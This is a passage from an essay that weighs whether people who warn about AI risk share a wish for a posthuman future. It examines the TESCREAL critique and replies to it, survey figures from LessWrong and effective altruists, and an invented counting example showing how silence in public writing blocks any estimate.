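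Some of them raised the subject anyway, because they had to decide what "disempowerment" meant. One respondent would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another excluded a future in which we deliberately hand power to "a successor species that retains many of our values". Both were saying that such a future wasn't the catastrophe they had in mind, and neither said they wanted it. The organisers chose which comments to print, so two out of 59 doesn't show how common such views were.

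Critics also disputed whether the 59 were typical. One commenter thought the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas that made up perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups with different views, including academic machine-learning researchers and people around Pause AI, a campaign to halt AI development. An organiser accepted the first commenter's description as fair for an event about existential risk, but said the attendees still disagreed widely.

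A vague "we" or "our" can hide the same difference. In *Discussion Thread*, the organisers of a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether it was better to prevent "our" extinction or to improve the future in other ways. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, because most of the value in the future probably lay in worlds with flourishing digital minds. The total therefore doesn't show whether people who voted to prevent extinction were thinking of their grandchildren or of digital minds.

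### Is it one movement?

Without a direct survey, critics and defenders argue about whether we can infer what people want from the people they associate with. Brennan thinks Torres confuses people's beliefs with the premises of the conversations they take part in. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both want voters to choose their leaders and the law to apply to everyone. The peasant could correctly call this liberal democracy, but it wouldn't follow that the two parties agreed about much else.

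Brennan's Silicon Valley example is Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. The last assumption is close to a wish for posthumanity, so Brennan concedes a lot to Torres here. But Brennan argues that others join the conversation without accepting all three assumptions. In Brennan's experience, it is "not uncommon" for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism.

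Brennan gives no number for this either, but LessWrong's 2023 survey provides a partial check on how well identifying with one TESCREAL movement predicts identifying with another. Asked whether they belonged to the effective altruism community, 28% of those who answered said yes, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no. On a seven-point scale of how far they identified as longtermists, 43% placed themselves above the midpoint and 35% below it. The movements overlap, but identifying with one is not a reliable sign of identifying with another. Because people can agree with a movement's ideas without joining it, the figures are stronger evidence against treating the communities as one than against Torres's claim that they share a vision.

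James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL label from the political left. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they accuse critics of imagining a reactionary bundle of philosophies promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They call the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments". They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the faults of these philosophies and keeps their hopes for technology. They discussed the subject again on the Bungacast podcast in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which also covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

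"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for what Torres and Gebru describe. Most of the links they point to are open, such as published essays, conferences and shared offices, and a person can put others in an unflattering category without accusing them of a plot. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case when they say that the politics of these movements vary. Hughes is both a transhumanist and a democratic socialist. Sirius recalls that when he edited the magazine, many people in the official transhumanist organisation considered themselves ordinary liberals.

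That variety doesn't make the wish for posthumanity rarer. A socialist who wants everyone to have access to enhancement may want posthumans as much as a libertarian does. Brennan's objection bears on how many people have the wish, while Hughes and Sennesh's is mainly about what kind of society those people want along with it.

Torres accepts that the movements are distinct and that some transhumanists are socialists or Mormons, but considers their differences small. Torres compares the ideologies to positions on a wall map six feet wide. Up close, each has its own place, but from across the room they merge into a single cluster, with Torres and Gebru more than five feet away. In Torres's view, people inside the cluster exaggerate the distances between them because of what Freud called the narcissism of small differences.

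The distance between two people on such a map depends on what it measures. Yudkowsky and Verdon are close together on a map of hopes for the distant future, but at opposite edges of a map of what governments should do about AI this year. On the second map, Yudkowsky is closer to Torres, who has also supported a moratorium on AI research. Both maps are accurate, but a voter or legislator will usually need the second.

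The map also doesn't show how many people are in the cluster. Torres's stricter test excludes anyone who rejects a posthuman future, but we would still need to know how many of the people who warn about AI reject one.

### What a count of public statements can and can't establish

Suppose a researcher read the published work of 20 well-known AI-risk thinkers to find out how many want a posthuman future. In this invented example, 8 say they want one, 5 reject it and 7 never mention it. If none of the silent 7 wants it, the share is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If all of them do, it is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so the published work doesn't show whether those who want it are a minority or a large majority.

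Leaving out the 7 silent people gives 8 out of 13, or 62%, but this assumes that they have the same views as the people who speak. They may be more likely to want posthumanity, or less. Torres told Sirius that longtermists avoid mentioning their real goals in public because they know how strange these sound. If that is true, the silent 7 may include many posthumanists. But some may be silent because they have never cared about becoming posthuman and so have little reason to write about it.

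Two small changes to the invented example make matters worse.

| Invented case | Want it | Reject it | Silent | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 well-known thinkers | 8 | 5 | 7 | 40–75% |
| The same 20, with a looser definition of "posthuman" | 11 | 2 | 7 | 55–90% |
| The original 20 plus 80 less prominent people | 12 | 9 | 79 | 12–91% |

In the second case, three of the five who rejected posthumanity object only to uploading and would like to live for several healthy centuries. They count as posthumanists under Bostrom's definition, although nobody has changed their mind. In the third, the researcher adds 80 people who work on AI risk but write little about the distant future, and 72 of them have said nothing on the subject. The sample is now five times as large but provides almost no information about how common the wish for posthumanity is.

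Closing a gap of that size would require asking the people who haven't stated a view, not just reading more carefully. Separate questions about longer life, enhanced abilities, uploading and replacement by AI would be preferable, since a single question about "posthumanity" would group together people who want very different things.

### Founders, researchers and signatories

The answer also depends heavily on whom one counts. The wish is common among the founders of the field around Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and their own essays document it well. But even this proportion depends on who counts as a founder. Including Bill Joy, for example, would lower it. He opposed merging with machines, and he published his warning when Yudkowsky was still urging people to hurry towards the singularity.

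Technical researchers are a much larger group, and most of them have published nothing about the far future. They may not resemble the founders, because people at the centre of these communities often differ from people at the edge. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports that in LessWrong's 2012 survey, about a sixth of the site's veterans had signed up to be frozen after death, while none of the newcomers had, even though the veterans gave cryonics a lower chance of working.

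Effective altruists show a similar pattern. A comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* cites larger surveys of the movement, in which global poverty ranked slightly ahead of AI risk as a priority, but highly engaged members favoured longtermist causes. Whether effective altruists are mainly concerned with the poor or the long-term future therefore depends on how involved someone must be to count as one, and their views on uploading can't be inferred from either priority.

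Safety researchers might still be as posthumanist as the founders. Many entered the field through Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, and people often adopt a teacher's hopes along with the arguments. But many others may have come from computer science or policy, with no particular interest in transhumanism. Adding one question to a survey of safety researchers could show which group is larger.

People who sign public statements are the largest group, and probably the one with the smallest share of posthumanists. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's signatories, for instance, include religious conservatives and trade unionists as well as a few transhumanists. If a survey counted researchers, founders and signatories together, the signatories would outnumber everyone else, and the result would depend mainly on which statement the survey used.

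A head count also gives Bostrom the same weight as someone who once signed a petition. Torres says that Hughes matters less than Bostrom because he has had less influence. Weighing people by influence is a reasonable way to study which ideas shaped the field, but it doesn't show how many people hold those ideas. A small number of posthumanists could have written most of the books that everybody else has read.
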